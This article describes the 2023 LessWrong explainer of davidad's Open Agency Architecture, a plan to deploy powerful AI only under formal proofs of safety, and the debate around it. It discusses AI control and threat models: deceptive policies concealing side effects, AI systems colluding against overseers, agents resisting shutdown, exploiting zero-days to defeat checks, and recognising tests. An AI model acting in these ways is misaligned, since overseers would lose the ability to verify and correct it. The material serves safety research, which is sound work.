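# "Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment": the 2023 explainer of the Open Agency Architecture and its reception on LessWrong

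## What the post explains and where the plan came from

Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* on 19 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI safety among other topics. The long post explains the Open Agency Architecture (OAA), a plan by David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", for using very powerful AI without having to trust it. Under the plan, people and AI systems write a formal description of the world. They then deploy an AI only if a computer proof shows that its behaviour stays within agreed limits inside that description.

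The plan aims to help end what people who worry about AI catastrophe often call the acute risk period, the time during which someone could still cause a catastrophe by building unsafe advanced AI. This is a narrower problem than giving an AI good values. One developer's caution does not end the period, because another developer may be careless. davidad asked what kind of AI system could ethically help end it without introducing catastrophic risks worse than the present ones. Ending it would take a pivotal process, a large intervention in the world. Kolly and Segerie give "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot as examples. An AI that can do such things can also do enormous damage, which is why the plan demands proof. davidad sees the result as a stopgap to prevent disaster while others work out what a fully trustworthy AI should value.

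Before proposing the plan, davidad co-invented a cryptocurrency and led a project at MIT to emulate a worm. He later joined ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Segerie is executive director of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris and founded ML4Good, a ten-day training course in AI safety, according to the OECD's profile, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*. Kolly contributed equally to the post and answered readers' questions under it.

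### From Drexler's model to the explainer

"Agency" in the plan's name means an organisation. Kolly and Segerie trace the name, and many of the high-level ideas, to Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, plans in private and then acts. Drexler proposed dividing the work into roles instead. Generative models, such as large language models, produce many candidate plans on request, and separate critics help people choose among them. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors provide the basis for revising it. Plans must pass between systems in a readable form, which makes them harder to keep secret. Drexler added that very capable models could fill any or all of these roles.

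The dates do not quite fit this account of the plan's origin. LessWrong's index page, *Open Agency Architecture*, dates Drexler's post to 22 February 2023, two months after davidad's draft of 20 December 2022. But the two were colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the questions and answers under the draft already cite Drexler's arguments that designers can make collusion between AI systems very unlikely. Drexler probably influenced the plan through conversation and earlier papers.

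davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) added mathematics to the separation of roles. Drexler's model relies on diverse critics and tolerance for faults, and requires neither a formal model of the world nor proofs. davidad's draft treats learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time as separate tasks. It cites MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, as a precedent. The draft is short and dense. davidad called it an early draft that was probably worth reading, but did not promise that it was clear or complete, and added a note in March 2024 that a later thesis written for ARIA had largely replaced it.

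Kolly and Segerie thought the public explanations of the plan were insufficient. One of them later recalled skimming the draft for fifteen minutes and deciding that the plan could not work, before reconsidering. They based their account on conversations with davidad, who proofread it and wrote much of the annex, which covers governance, a roadmap and first research projects. The post is therefore good evidence of what davidad had in mind in the spring of 2023, but weaker evidence that the plan is sound, although Kolly and Segerie include a list of their own criticisms.

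The explainer drew a larger response than the draft, with 167 points (LessWrong's tally of readers' votes) and 40 comments, against 80 points and 22 comments for the draft. It also ranked 24th of 214 in the forum's yearly review for 2023 posts, in which users judge older posts by how well they have lasted. The results table lists it as number 23 because the numbering starts at zero. Segerie's attack on the usual case for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, is two places below.

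*No, You Need to Write Clearer*, a post from later that April, links to the explainer, probably in a sentence that links every word to a different approach to AI safety to show how little the field agrees on. The post does not use the explainer as an example of bad writing, and its text never mentions OAA. A quarrel over how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, explains himself in public prompted the post.

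### The four steps

Kolly and Segerie assume, without much argument, that two rival approaches will fail. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a language model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. They assume that no variation of it will align such models either. The second is reverse-engineering an arbitrary trained network. They think it would be easier to build something understandable piece by piece from the start.

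davidad gives a fuller reason in the replies under the draft. A useful neural network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it, but the same need not hold for a description of the world. The game of Go has simple rules, while the best play in Go goes far beyond what any human understands. davidad's bet is that people can understand the rules of the real world well enough, in this sense, and then rely on a proof about the play.

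One commenter on the draft worked through part of the plan using a single example task. The AI must put on a plate two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level, without having any other large effect on the world. This requires biotechnology that nobody has, and an AI able to invent it could do many other things.

The first step, understanding the problem, takes most of the labour. Its main product is the world model, an explicit, human-readable formal description of how the world changes in response to actions. AI systems that davidad calls modellers draft it from existing science, and people check it line by line, much as programmers review each other's code. Kolly and Segerie take the modellers to be language models with nearly human-level general ability. They compare the world model to a mixture of Google Earth and the video games Grand Theft Auto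 IV and Kerbal Space Program. It describes the world at several scales, depending on the task. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment in a room, the model must include the laws of chemistry so that a checker can rule out an explosion; without the experiment, it can usually leave out the molecules. For the strawberries, it would have to cover scales from quantum chemistry to fruit and plates. davidad would also have some modellers look for events that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, since these may expose mistakes.

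The same step produces the desiderata, which are formal conditions that the AI's behaviour must meet. Most of them prohibit harm. Kolly and Segerie give the examples that the AI should not raise people's probability of dying and should not physically hurt them. The strawberry task has one positive condition, the two matching strawberries, and one broad prohibition on other large effects. Language models acting as elicitors help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors red-team the conditions by searching for extreme situations in which all of them hold but people would still be unhappy.

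In the plan, an agenda-setting system proposes which physical phenomenon or moral condition to formalise next. The world model and the preferences each have a version-control system, similar to the Git software that programmers use to track changes, which records edits, approvals and disagreements. When the world model gains a new concept, people may have to rewrite older desiderata to fit it.

The second step, devising a plan, means finding a policy. A policy is a rule, here usually a trained neural network, that chooses actions based on what it has observed and done so far. Language models suggest rough strategies, which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then improves inside the world model. The reward comes from a combination of the desiderata. In davidad's draft, a verified simulator also supplies the training with pessimistic runs that show how the current policy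 could go wrong.

Once a policy performs well enough, it undergoes model checking, an automated procedure that proves whether a system satisfies a stated property within a formal model. Other AI systems supply hints about where to search for the proof, and davidad wants algorithms in which a bad or even malicious hint can slow the search but cannot cause a false claim to be accepted. People would need to understand only the small program that verifies the proof, not the proof itself.

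More than one policy may result, and stakeholders will not all rank them the same way. A bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder can expect to gain from each policy and picks a Pareto-optimal one, where no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Stakeholders would have much more to bargain over in a pivotal process than in the two-strawberries example.

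In step three, people use interpretability and red-teaming, the ordinary tools of AI safety, to examine the solution. Kolly and Segerie note that interpretability may be unnecessary for preventing extinction if the model checking works, but davidad expects at least one stakeholder to insist on some. This step is more political in the draft, where stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, then decide whether to deploy, perhaps by weighted majority vote.

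Step four is to carry out the plan. The policy that passed is high-level and does little directly. It produces reward specifications, which are used to train narrow agents for small jobs such as writing code, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient. The agents train in simulators that cover a small part of the world model in finer detail. For the strawberries, one agent might grow plant tissue and another might handle the plate. A separate module estimates the state of the world from cameras and other sensors and passes the estimate to the narrow agents, while the high-level policy mostly gets abstract reports of success or failure.

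Every agent also has a time limit, after which its reward turns negative unless it has moved smoothly to a shutdown state. Kolly and Segerie suggest perhaps a minute for a narrow agent and a week for the high-level policy, after which people could start everything again if they disliked the outcome. In the draft, the founding coalition might instead give the top-level policy "some number of decades", which would make switching it on a very different decision. Kolly and Segerie would also like other limits, such as restricting where an agent may act or requiring several policies to agree, as redundant systems do in aircraft. People can also delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps, a remedy meant more for bugs than for an AI with bad aims.

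A commenter on the explainer described the plan as an elaborate system of boxes. The powerful AI runs on physically isolated hardware and can affect the world only by proposing policies within the world model, and those policies must pass the formal check. On this reading, the plan might be safe even if the AI were wholly unaligned.

### States, actions and certificates

Kolly and Segerie end the post by giving the type of each part of davidad's diagram, meaning the kind of mathematical object it is. *S* is the set of possible states of the world, *A* the set of possible actions and *O* the set of possible observations. The world model pairs an observation function from *S* to *O*, which gives a partial view of each state, with a transition rule, which takes a state and an action and returns a credal set over the next states.

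A credal set is a set of probability distributions, used when no single distribution can be justified. Suppose the chance that a robot arm drops the plate is between 1 and 3 per cent, with no good reason to prefer any figure in that range. A credal set can include a distribution for every figure in the range, instead of the single distribution an ordinary probabilistic model requires. A cautious planner then assumes 3 per cent. davidad's sets are convex, so they also contain every mixture of their members.

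Both the draft and the explainer use the term infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning and decision that works with credal sets and judges actions by their worst-case expected result. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its originators, commented on the explainer before publication. davidad says in a footnote that the draft mostly needs just the credal sets, an idea that mathematicians have rediscovered many times under different names. Credal sets are used for known dangers that can't be given a precise probability. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a market crash that a standard pricing model leaves out. An analyst must allow for the crash without knowing how likely it is. Credal sets don't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

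A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on. Desiderata are functions that pick out the desirable trajectories, and a separate value function scores each desideratum. This is one reason the world model has to be explicit. As another commenter in the thread put it, the checker could not verify the conditions in a black box such as a language model. A policy, usually written π, takes the whole history of actions and observations and returns a probability distribution over the next action.

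Last comes the certificate, a proof that the probability of meeting all the desiderata lies within a stated interval. Because the transition rule returns credal sets, a guarantee has to hold for every distribution *P* that the world model allows when the policy is π:

*P*(the trajectory meets all the desiderata) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the largest risk of failure that the stakeholders will accept. For the strawberry task, the proof must show that, under every model, this policy has a high probability of putting the two strawberries on the plate and doing nothing else of consequence.

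The commenter who worked through that task also explained why the set of models should catch a deceptive policy. If an AI tries to conceal a harmful side effect from its overseers, the side effect should appear in at least one model in the set, and the proof will then fail. But if the set is so wide that a policy must survive every freak event physics permits, no useful policy will pass. The commenter thought that striking this balance was a large, hidden part of the plan's work, and told davidad that a toy example should show it if it is possible. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on a to-do list.

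## The four assumptions and the case for the plan

The plan assumes, among other things, that a set of models can be wide enough to expose a deceptive policy and still let a useful one through. In the draft, davidad lists four assumptions and claims that the plan would work if all four are true. Kolly and Segerie restate each one in plainer terms, which sometimes changes what is being assumed.

### Scientific Sufficiency

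In the draft, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can train a purely descriptive world model that covers "enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period". A group of humans must also fully understand this model the way humans understand existing science, though no single person has to understand all of it.

Kolly and Segerie instead describe a simulation so precise that an AI verified inside it would also behave properly in the real world. They say it must also be efficient enough to train a policy in. Their statement of the hypothesis leaves out human understanding, though elsewhere in their account people still check the model line by line.

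The word "simulation" matters more because it suggests a copy of the world. A model of critical dynamics can leave out anything irrelevant to the task or the harms in question, and it can give a range where knowledge is incomplete. In the thread under the explainer, one reader proposed "The Truman Show for AI" as a summary, after the film about a man who unknowingly lives on a television set. Another replied that the world model was more like a very coarse projection of the world, which is closer to the draft.

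davidad's main reason for believing the hypothesis is comparative. Building a readable world model seemed much more tractable than getting a finished network to reveal everything it knows. davidad conceded that the precedent of MuZero, the game-playing program, does not stretch this far, because nobody trained its internal model to be readable.

According to the draft's replies, the modelling would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. The AI would apply its faster-than-human ingenuity to engineering, when it searches for a policy. davidad also suspected that existing data cannot settle most open questions in physics, so even a very capable AI could not deduce much physics the modellers had missed.

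Kolly and Segerie argue that the model can stop at quantum chemistry and doesn't need a unified theory of physics, because a policy that passes the check would be too cautious to interfere with experiments at a particle accelerator. They note that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, and that AI will eventually write such games quickly. Extracting the science from two million papers, only a handful of them crucial, seemed to them only a bit harder. The games are some evidence that a project this large is feasible, but not that the model would be accurate, since a game only has to convince its players.

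### What a certificate covers

davidad used to share a common objection to plans of this kind, which critics had made against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI. No formal model can prove anything about effects in the real world, the objection runs, because the map is not the territory. By the time of the draft davidad agreed with Russell that good enough maps were plausible, but thought it quite likely that only credal sets, or something like them, could provide them.

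As an invented example, suppose the stakeholders allow a fleet of construction robots at most a 1 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone. The modellers cannot agree on how people behave around the robots, so the credal set contains several distributions. Across the set, the probability of serious injury ranges from 0.5 to 2 per cent under policy A and from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent under policy B. Only B receives a certificate, because A exceeds the limit in the worst case.

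An analyst using a single distribution might have approved A. If the analyst gave 80 per cent of the weight to the model that puts A's risk at 0.5 per cent and 20 per cent to the model that puts it at 2 per cent, the combined risk would be 0.8 per cent. With a credal set, nobody can get a policy approved by choosing favourable weights.

If the true distribution lies in the set, B's risk is at most 0.9 per cent. But if the robots' glue gives off a toxic gas that no modeller included, the true distribution lies outside the set and the proof does not bound B's real risk. That risk could be 0.2 per cent or 30 per cent, and the theorem would still be true of the model. The modellers could add the gas, but if B's risk under the new model came to 1.2 per cent, B would lose its certificate too.

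### Deontic Sufficiency

"Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. The first part of the draft's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that there is a set of features of finite trajectories, understandable to humans, such that keeping every feature near 0 makes existential safety (avoiding an existential catastrophe) very likely. The second part is that technology within the reach of science can keep them at 0 with high probability. A footnote adds that during an initial period, while the AI builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", only the difference made by its own actions would count, not harm that would have happened anyway.

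In Kolly and Segerie's version, the hypothesis is that people can find desiderata adequate to keep the AI from undesirable behaviour. This sounds harder to satisfy than the draft's hypothesis, because "undesirable" covers far more than existential catastrophe. But their version also omits the second half of the draft's hypothesis, which makes it sound easier in another way, since a list of prohibitions that no useful policy can obey would satisfy it.

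Their best illustration, which comes from davidad, is that someone who understands nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The limit works because loudness is measurable and closely tied to hearing damage, though it does not distinguish good music from bad.

*Safety First*, a later post built mostly from davidad's statements, claims that it may be possible to avoid terrible outcomes without solving the problem of getting everything people want. davidad calls the first task "de-pessimizing," which means specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited jobs, such as supplying clean water. He differs here from Russell, whose proposals have an AI infer human values. davidad would instead have people and AI systems turn conversations into a readable formal statement, and he believes that the present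 stage does not require putting much of human values into a machine.

The plan needs a quantity to serve as its decibel, and davidad proposes the boundary around a living thing. The draft credits recent work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety theorists, on defining boundaries mathematically. The definition uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Once an observer knows the blanket's state, the outside gives no further information about the inside. For a person, the blanket is roughly the skin and the senses. Most of the desiderata would then prohibit violations of such blankets.

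Violence and pandemics cross a person's boundary from outside, so a rule against boundary violations covers them. Cancer develops inside the boundary, so the rule doesn't cover it, and an AI that reached in to treat it would conflict with the rule. davidad therefore said that OAA probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer. This omission would be serious in a theory of what is good for people, but it matters little if the theory only has to explain how to prevent their extinction.

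Defining harm this way could also make the world model smaller. One commenter, guessing how davidad would answer a reader, wrote that the model would need detailed chemistry and physics, to rule out weapons, radiation or the removal of oxygen, but only rough economics and politics. The commenter would remain a bit sceptical until someone produced the mathematical model of human boundaries or a convincing prototype. davidad has also been tentative about the approach, calling the picture in *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency" and welcoming anything better.

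One objection to writing the conditions formally was that people cannot reliably evaluate even a few hundred lines of formal text. davidad replied that people's informal judgements are inconsistent too, and that laws, which draw increasingly formal lines around definitely bad things, seem to have reduced those things a great deal. davidad also cited Google's several billion lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people, as evidence that people can review formal text on a huge scale. AI assistants could help, but reading their summaries could not replace understanding the conditions. Code review is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because programmers find many of their mistakes when the program runs, and the important mistakes in the conditions have to be found earlier.

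A commenter on *Safety First* accepted that survival is much easier to specify. The commenter guessed that a zoo's manual on how not to kill its orangutans might run to a few hundred pages, and that much of it would apply to humans. But language models have already been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like and dislike. The commenter argued that anyone with enough control over an AI to prevent extinction could also tell it to avoid whatever a language model predicts people would object to, so a short list of prohibitions mainly helps plans that need mathematics.

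### Model-Checking Feasibility

The draft's third hypothesis is that people could train policies whose performance a formally verified checker can bound with high confidence, relative to the world model and the safety conditions. Very capable AI would guide the checker, but could affect only the efficiency of its search, not its correctness. All this must become possible soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

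Kolly and Segerie reduce this hypothesis to the possibility of proving bounds on how well the AI will meet the desiderata. They leave out the deadline and the coalition, which they raise instead among their criticisms of the plan. This makes the hypothesis look purely technical, but in the draft it would be false if the method arrived ten years too late. Their wording also leaves out the idea of training policies that are easy to check. As one commenter explained, training can penalise any action that the world model cannot confidently clear, which pushes the policy towards simpler behaviour.

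Branch and bound, one of the algorithms davidad has in mind, can safely use help from a capable AI. To prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit, the program calculates a conservative upper bound on the output for a whole region of possible inputs. If the bound is below the limit, the limit holds throughout that region. Otherwise, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part. An AI can suggest where to split, but the program calculates every bound itself.

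Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, davidad also mentions a competition in which entrants proved some properties of VGG16, a well-known image-recognition network. Those proofs concern resistance to small changes in an image, which is very different from the consequences of a plan carried out in the world. davidad did not expect existing methods to scale well, and placed more hope in AI-guided search and a better framework for building world models. davidad thought the proofs would be sound but the bounds might be too loose to be useful. In the invented example, a checker that could show only that B's risk was below 1.4 per cent would have to reject B, although B is safe enough.

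If the hypothesis holds, it addresses inner misalignment, a problem that worries many safety researchers. This occurs when a network learns a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil, and the difference may show only in unfamiliar situations. davidad replied that the bad behaviour is what matters, and that model checking could rule it out whatever its cause. A checker works on the entire network, including the parts that a human interpreter can't make sense of. But davidad added that the behaviour is ruled out only relative to the formal specification. A deceptive network cannot get round a sound proof, but it can do harm that the specification fails to describe.

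Collusion is a separate worry, since the plan uses many AI systems that might cooperate against their overseers. Drexler's arguments convinced davidad that designers can prevent this, though davidad thought it would take careful design and large groups of systems. davidad agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained contest between two AIs, such as a debate, collusion probably becomes almost certain as the systems grow more capable. Suggestions to a proof search seemed to davidad a poor channel for collusion. Drexler added in the thread that his argument does not depend on limiting the systems' intelligence.

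### Time-Bounded Optimization

davidad was "pretty confident" of the last assumption, which the draft calls a thesis. It holds that designers can put time limits on reinforcement learning so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, meaning that they do not fix the future in ways people cannot later undo. Kolly and Segerie restate it as the claim that researchers can find training methods and rewards that encourage time-bounded behaviour. They use it mainly to avoid the problem of corrigibility, which is how to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off.

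An agent that can keep earning reward indefinitely has a reason to resist being switched off, because it earns nothing once it is off. The plan's penalty for running past a deadline is meant to remove that reason. If the penalty is large enough, the agent has nothing to gain by gathering power for later use.

davidad calls this a shutdown timer and not a shutdown button. The operators choose the stopping time in advance, and the reward gives the agent no reason to welcome an earlier stop. Nor does the timer remove temptations that come from elsewhere. An agent might still set up something that outlasts it if another party would pay for that with help before the deadline.

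The draft suggests a top-level policy lasting decades, while the explainer gives the example of a week. Over decades, the coalition would be relying on the AI to protect people, and the prohibitions would have to hold up while it transforms the world, whereas a shorter policy lets people review the results and reconsider after a week. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks, but they thought relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

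The explainer did not misread the shorter period, since davidad put the top-level limit at days in a later reply, with human operators deciding whether to redeploy the agent. davidad added that this works only if training does not reward the agent for what happens after the pause. Joe Collman, another commenter, later asked whether time-bounded goals also give up any guarantee about outcomes beyond the deadline. The question is fair, because an agent can shut down on time and leave something dangerous running.

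### "A flop rather than a catastrophe"

davidad thought all four assumptions quite plausible, especially beside those behind other long-term hopes for AI safety. If one proved false, people would be able to detect the failure before deployment, and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". In a later discussion davidad named paralysis, an AI that does nothing, as the most likely failure. Even then some valuable tasks might remain possible, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals, though these would not end the acute risk period.

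This is the best argument for trying the plan, but it does not apply equally to all four assumptions. If model checking is infeasible, there is no certificate and nobody deploys anything. But a certificate can be valid even if the world model omits something important, as in the toxic gas example, or if the list of desiderata has a gap. The plan's red-teaming may find many such mistakes beforehand, but there is no proof that it has found them all.

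Kolly and Segerie also expected the plan to bring benefits even if it fell short. Work on world models and human preferences could help other research programmes, and much of this work suits academics. An international coalition would improve coordination on AI, and governments might find a joint project easier to accept than a slowdown. The plan addresses deliberate misuse as well as accidents, which could widen its appeal. They contrasted it with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to have AI systems work out how to align AI, and wrote that davidad's plan at least "does not destroy the world with an AI race if it fails".

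Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, had objected to Drexler's ideas. Soares argued that dividing an AI into separate services either loses what is essential to intelligence, which makes the services useless, or leaves enough general intelligence in one of them to bring back the whole alignment problem. Such plans, he said, "route around" the central problems without solving them. davidad replied that in OAA the general intelligence is in the search for a policy, where formal specifications and model checking direct it at the right objective. davidad accepted that OAA routes around the central problem if that problem is to build a system to which humanity would happily defer forever, but argued that short timelines and slow progress in theory made a compromise necessary.

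One commenter thought this set the bar too high. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains understanding people lack and uses it to achieve something impressive without killing them. davidad again answered that the new understanding would be engineering, tested against a model of known science. The plan therefore depends heavily on Scientific Sufficiency. If ending the acute risk period takes new science, people would have to trust the AI's discoveries before adding them to the model.

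The commenter who worked through the two-strawberries task also argued that finding a policy that provably completes it is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. The search for that policy also tends to exploit any gap between the formal statement of the task and what people meant by it. The commenter still thought a formal statement would be worth having, even if it could not withstand a superintelligence. The commenter wanted davidad's toy example to show a new, milder kind of optimisation, in which a policy neither keeps pushing for improvement nor simply stops at the first acceptable result.

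Outside support was similarly limited. In the explainer's conclusion, Soares doubts that davidad's technical hopes will work out, but credits him with "a plan that is maybe feasible if they do work out". Another commenter was enthusiastic only about testing one narrow technical part and had not looked closely at the rest. If that part worked, the commenter would be hopeful mostly because of its other uses.

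The warmest supporter in the thread had spent more than twenty hours with davidad over two months, and promised time and resources. This supporter gave the plan a 10–20 per cent chance of becoming a credible alternative to scaled-up language models within a couple of years, mainly citing davidad's broad knowledge, ready answers to technical questions, success with a cryptocurrency and talent for recruiting researchers. These personal strengths are reasons to fund someone, but weak evidence that the four assumptions are true. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a later post, calls the plan's successor at ARIA the most credible alternative to scaled transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, partly because its author expected ambitious interpretability to fail.

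davidad's own estimate was about 30 per cent that OAA would work in time, with the wish that humanity had a more feasible plan. davidad has since left the ARIA post and lowered his estimate of the chance of AI doom to 5 per cent, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode in which he also describes a turn towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true.

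## Whether the world can be modelled and a policy verified

davidad agreed that the world model would be one of the most significant science projects in human history, but thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator at CERN. Kolly and Segerie report this comparison without a budget. They take heart from other big projects that worked, including Google Maps and some Airbus models that have never had a severe accident. But the engineers on those projects could mostly rely on established theory, and parts of the theory behind the world model did not exist in 2023.

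As far as Kolly and Segerie knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation. They did not know how to train a policy inside one or whether the computation would be feasible. Reviewers would also be hard to find, because the project would need experts from many sciences to check its work, and Vanessa Kosoy reportedly said that only three people in the world fully understood the series of posts that sets out infra-Bayesianism. Kolly and Segerie hoped that friendlier software would help, such as AlgebraicJulia, which is meant to make category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) usable by non-mathematicians.

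The plan also needs a single framework for very different kinds of model, and davidad was looking for one. Some sciences use equations for quantities that change continuously under random noise, others model systems that jump between separate states, and others use logical rules with probabilities attached. One research problem in the explainer's annex is to find a mathematical setting that supports general forms of both calculus and probability. Kolly and Segerie thought researchers should deal with this and the missing simulations before going much further, since both could be studied separately from the rest of the plan.

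The annex suggests a way to make training data for turning existing science into formal text. A language model would translate a collection of models written in an existing language such as PRISM, which describes probabilistic systems, into plain English. It would then be trained on the reversed pairs to translate English into PRISM. Kolly and Segerie thought the full world model would probably need a new programming language. One commenter objected that a new language would have many bugs and no libraries, and might take about five years to mature even with wide industrial use. The commenter suggested trying an existing language, Haskell, instead.

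Another commenter had serious doubts about how much computing power it would take to train the policy. Rewards in such a simulation would be rare, so the commenter proposed a preparatory stage in which the policy learns from a language model's plans. Even this stage might take orders of magnitude more computing power than the leading language models of 2024–2026. Any new scientific finding could also make the world model outdated.

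### The zero-day objection

A commenter, probably Fabien Roger, tested the cost estimate on the modest task of showing on a screen which Python program is running on a computer. An AI could defeat this by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the people responsible for fixing the software. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw, or people would have to formally verify all the software and hardware. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the collider fails.

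The commenter also suggested a less demanding option, in which the world model would be simple and conservative, and return "maybe a zero-day" as soon as the AI tried something outside the behaviour it described. Another reader replied that this was closer to the idea, and that during training the system would reject and penalise any action for which the model could not confidently rule out an exploit. Existing verification tools work similarly. They calculate an overestimate of what a program might do, which takes much less computation than an exact answer but means they sometimes fail to clear a safe program.

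This led the two commenters to distinguish between guarantees about states and guarantees about actions. Let *b*(*s*, *a*) be the worst-case probability of catastrophe if the AI takes action *a* in state *s*. If nothing restricts what the AI does next, a guarantee about the state must cover every action available to it:

max over *a* of *b*(*s*, *a*) ≤ ε

A guarantee about one action requires *b*(*s*, *a*) ≤ ε only for that action. Suppose a laptop has an undiscovered flaw that a certain malformed file would trigger. A guarantee about all available actions fails, because opening that file is one of them. A guarantee about displaying the time may still hold. Nobody has to find the flaw if they can show that displaying the time is extremely unlikely to trigger it.

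The first commenter accepted that guarantees about actions seemed easier, but guessed that no foreseeable method could provide them with few enough false alarms to compete with ordinary software. The screen was meant only as a minimal example, and computers are an easy case. The commenter could not see how to begin proving that a sentence would not persuade people in ways they would have objected to beforehand. The other reader said that "a sponge would do" if a complete guarantee were the only aim, and agreed that how much one could ask of such an AI was "wide open".

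A sceptic returned to the example in 2024, arguing that caution does not help if the world model cannot distinguish safe code from code that exploits a flaw, because the system would have to reject all code. Telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. This argument is most convincing when the AI writes new software, since the action to be cleared may be thousands of lines long, and less so for routine computer use, where a short list of permitted operations could provide much of the protection needed.

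For new software, the annex suggests scaling up the methods used to formally verify programs such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. A later reviewer understood davidad to want everything on the computer verified. That would mean accepting the laborious option in the original objection and relying on AI to reduce the work.

### "Only" quantum chemistry

Kolly and Segerie wrote that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels". A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation replied that "only" greatly understated the difficulty. The commenter said that simulations still could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor, and that just estimating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide could take days on hundreds of processor cores. A room of 50 cubic metres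 contains about 5 × 10²⁸ such cubes.

Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that simulating an entire room from its molecules is infeasible, and their model would use coarser theories wherever these are good enough. But the chemist's objection applies where they are not. People would want a superintelligent AI because it might find designs without searching through every possibility, but the people checking its designs would still have to do the slow calculation. If the AI designed a nanomachine that depended on a weak force that current approximations handle badly, checking it would require a better theory than anyone has.

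Another commenter answered that solving quantum chemistry was a job for a specialised model like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and that a superintelligent AI would also develop such a tool instead of working out the chemistry directly. Such a model would be faster, but it would not provide a proof. A trained predictor can be accurate on average but badly wrong on unusual molecules, and a policy search might select those molecules because the predictor's errors make them look safe or useful. To use the predictor in a certificate, the modellers would need a reliable limit on its errors. Otherwise they would have to prohibit unfamiliar chemistry, which might also rule out the nanobots that the explainer gives as an example of a pivotal process.

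The chemist did not think the objection defeated the whole plan. In the chemist's alternative, the AI would provide recipes and describe their expected effects, and people, rather than the AI, would test them in tightly sealed laboratories. This seems sensible, but it requires trusting the AI to describe its recipes honestly, and the original plan was designed to avoid the need for such trust.

People are harder to model than molecules in some ways, and one reader feared that simulating hundreds of millions of intelligent agents would take too much computation. Kolly replied that rough models of economics and politics would be enough, because the proof only has to show that the AI does not physically harm anyone.

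This works better for some pivotal processes than for others. A robot that removes the oxygen from a room does harm through physics, which the model would describe in detail. A very persuasive chatbot, the explainer's other example, would affect the world almost entirely through what people believe and do. Another commenter doubted that anyone could model societies, markets or ecosystems accurately over long periods, especially once the plan had become part of the society being modelled. They would have kept the formal conditions and the bargaining, but applied them to fairly short-term plans suggested by people or language models.

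Others thought the standard of accuracy was too high. One reader called it "infeasible rigor", presumably in pursuit of more than 95 per cent confidence, and expected that a less precise model could give about 80 per cent. Researchers would test the AI in varied simulated worlds and check that its good behaviour did not depend on the details of any one of them. Such tests would be easier than a proof but, unlike a proof, they are weak evidence about an AI that can recognise a test.

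### The robot factory

A reviewer in LessWrong's yearly review of 2023 posts asked how the plan would let an AI design a superhumanly efficient robot factory and prove that it is safe. The reviewer also asked whether AI systems could run household robots, write software for people's computers or design goods for manufacture. The reviewer found a provably safe robot factory quite implausible, but thought AI would need to manage at least this much to be useful. The reviewer also found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. davidad had explained more specific tricks in person, but they had not changed the reviewer's mind very much.

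Parts of the factory problem look manageable. The building is enclosed, and a proof that a robot arm never enters an area where people work needs only geometry, mechanics and reliable sensors. The robots the factory sells are a harder problem because they go into homes and streets, where their owners can change their software or use them as weapons. A certificate for the factory might reasonably leave out these risks, but a certificate that the whole project does not raise anyone's chance of dying would have to cover them.

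The reviewer and davidad also disagreed about how much existing AI could do. The reviewer was very sceptical that AI systems built before mid-2024 could run a Tesla factory without people for a year at more than a tenth of its normal productivity, but davidad was more optimistic. The reviewer noted that this disagreement matters mainly for how soon AI could help write the world model, since proving the factory safe is a separate problem.

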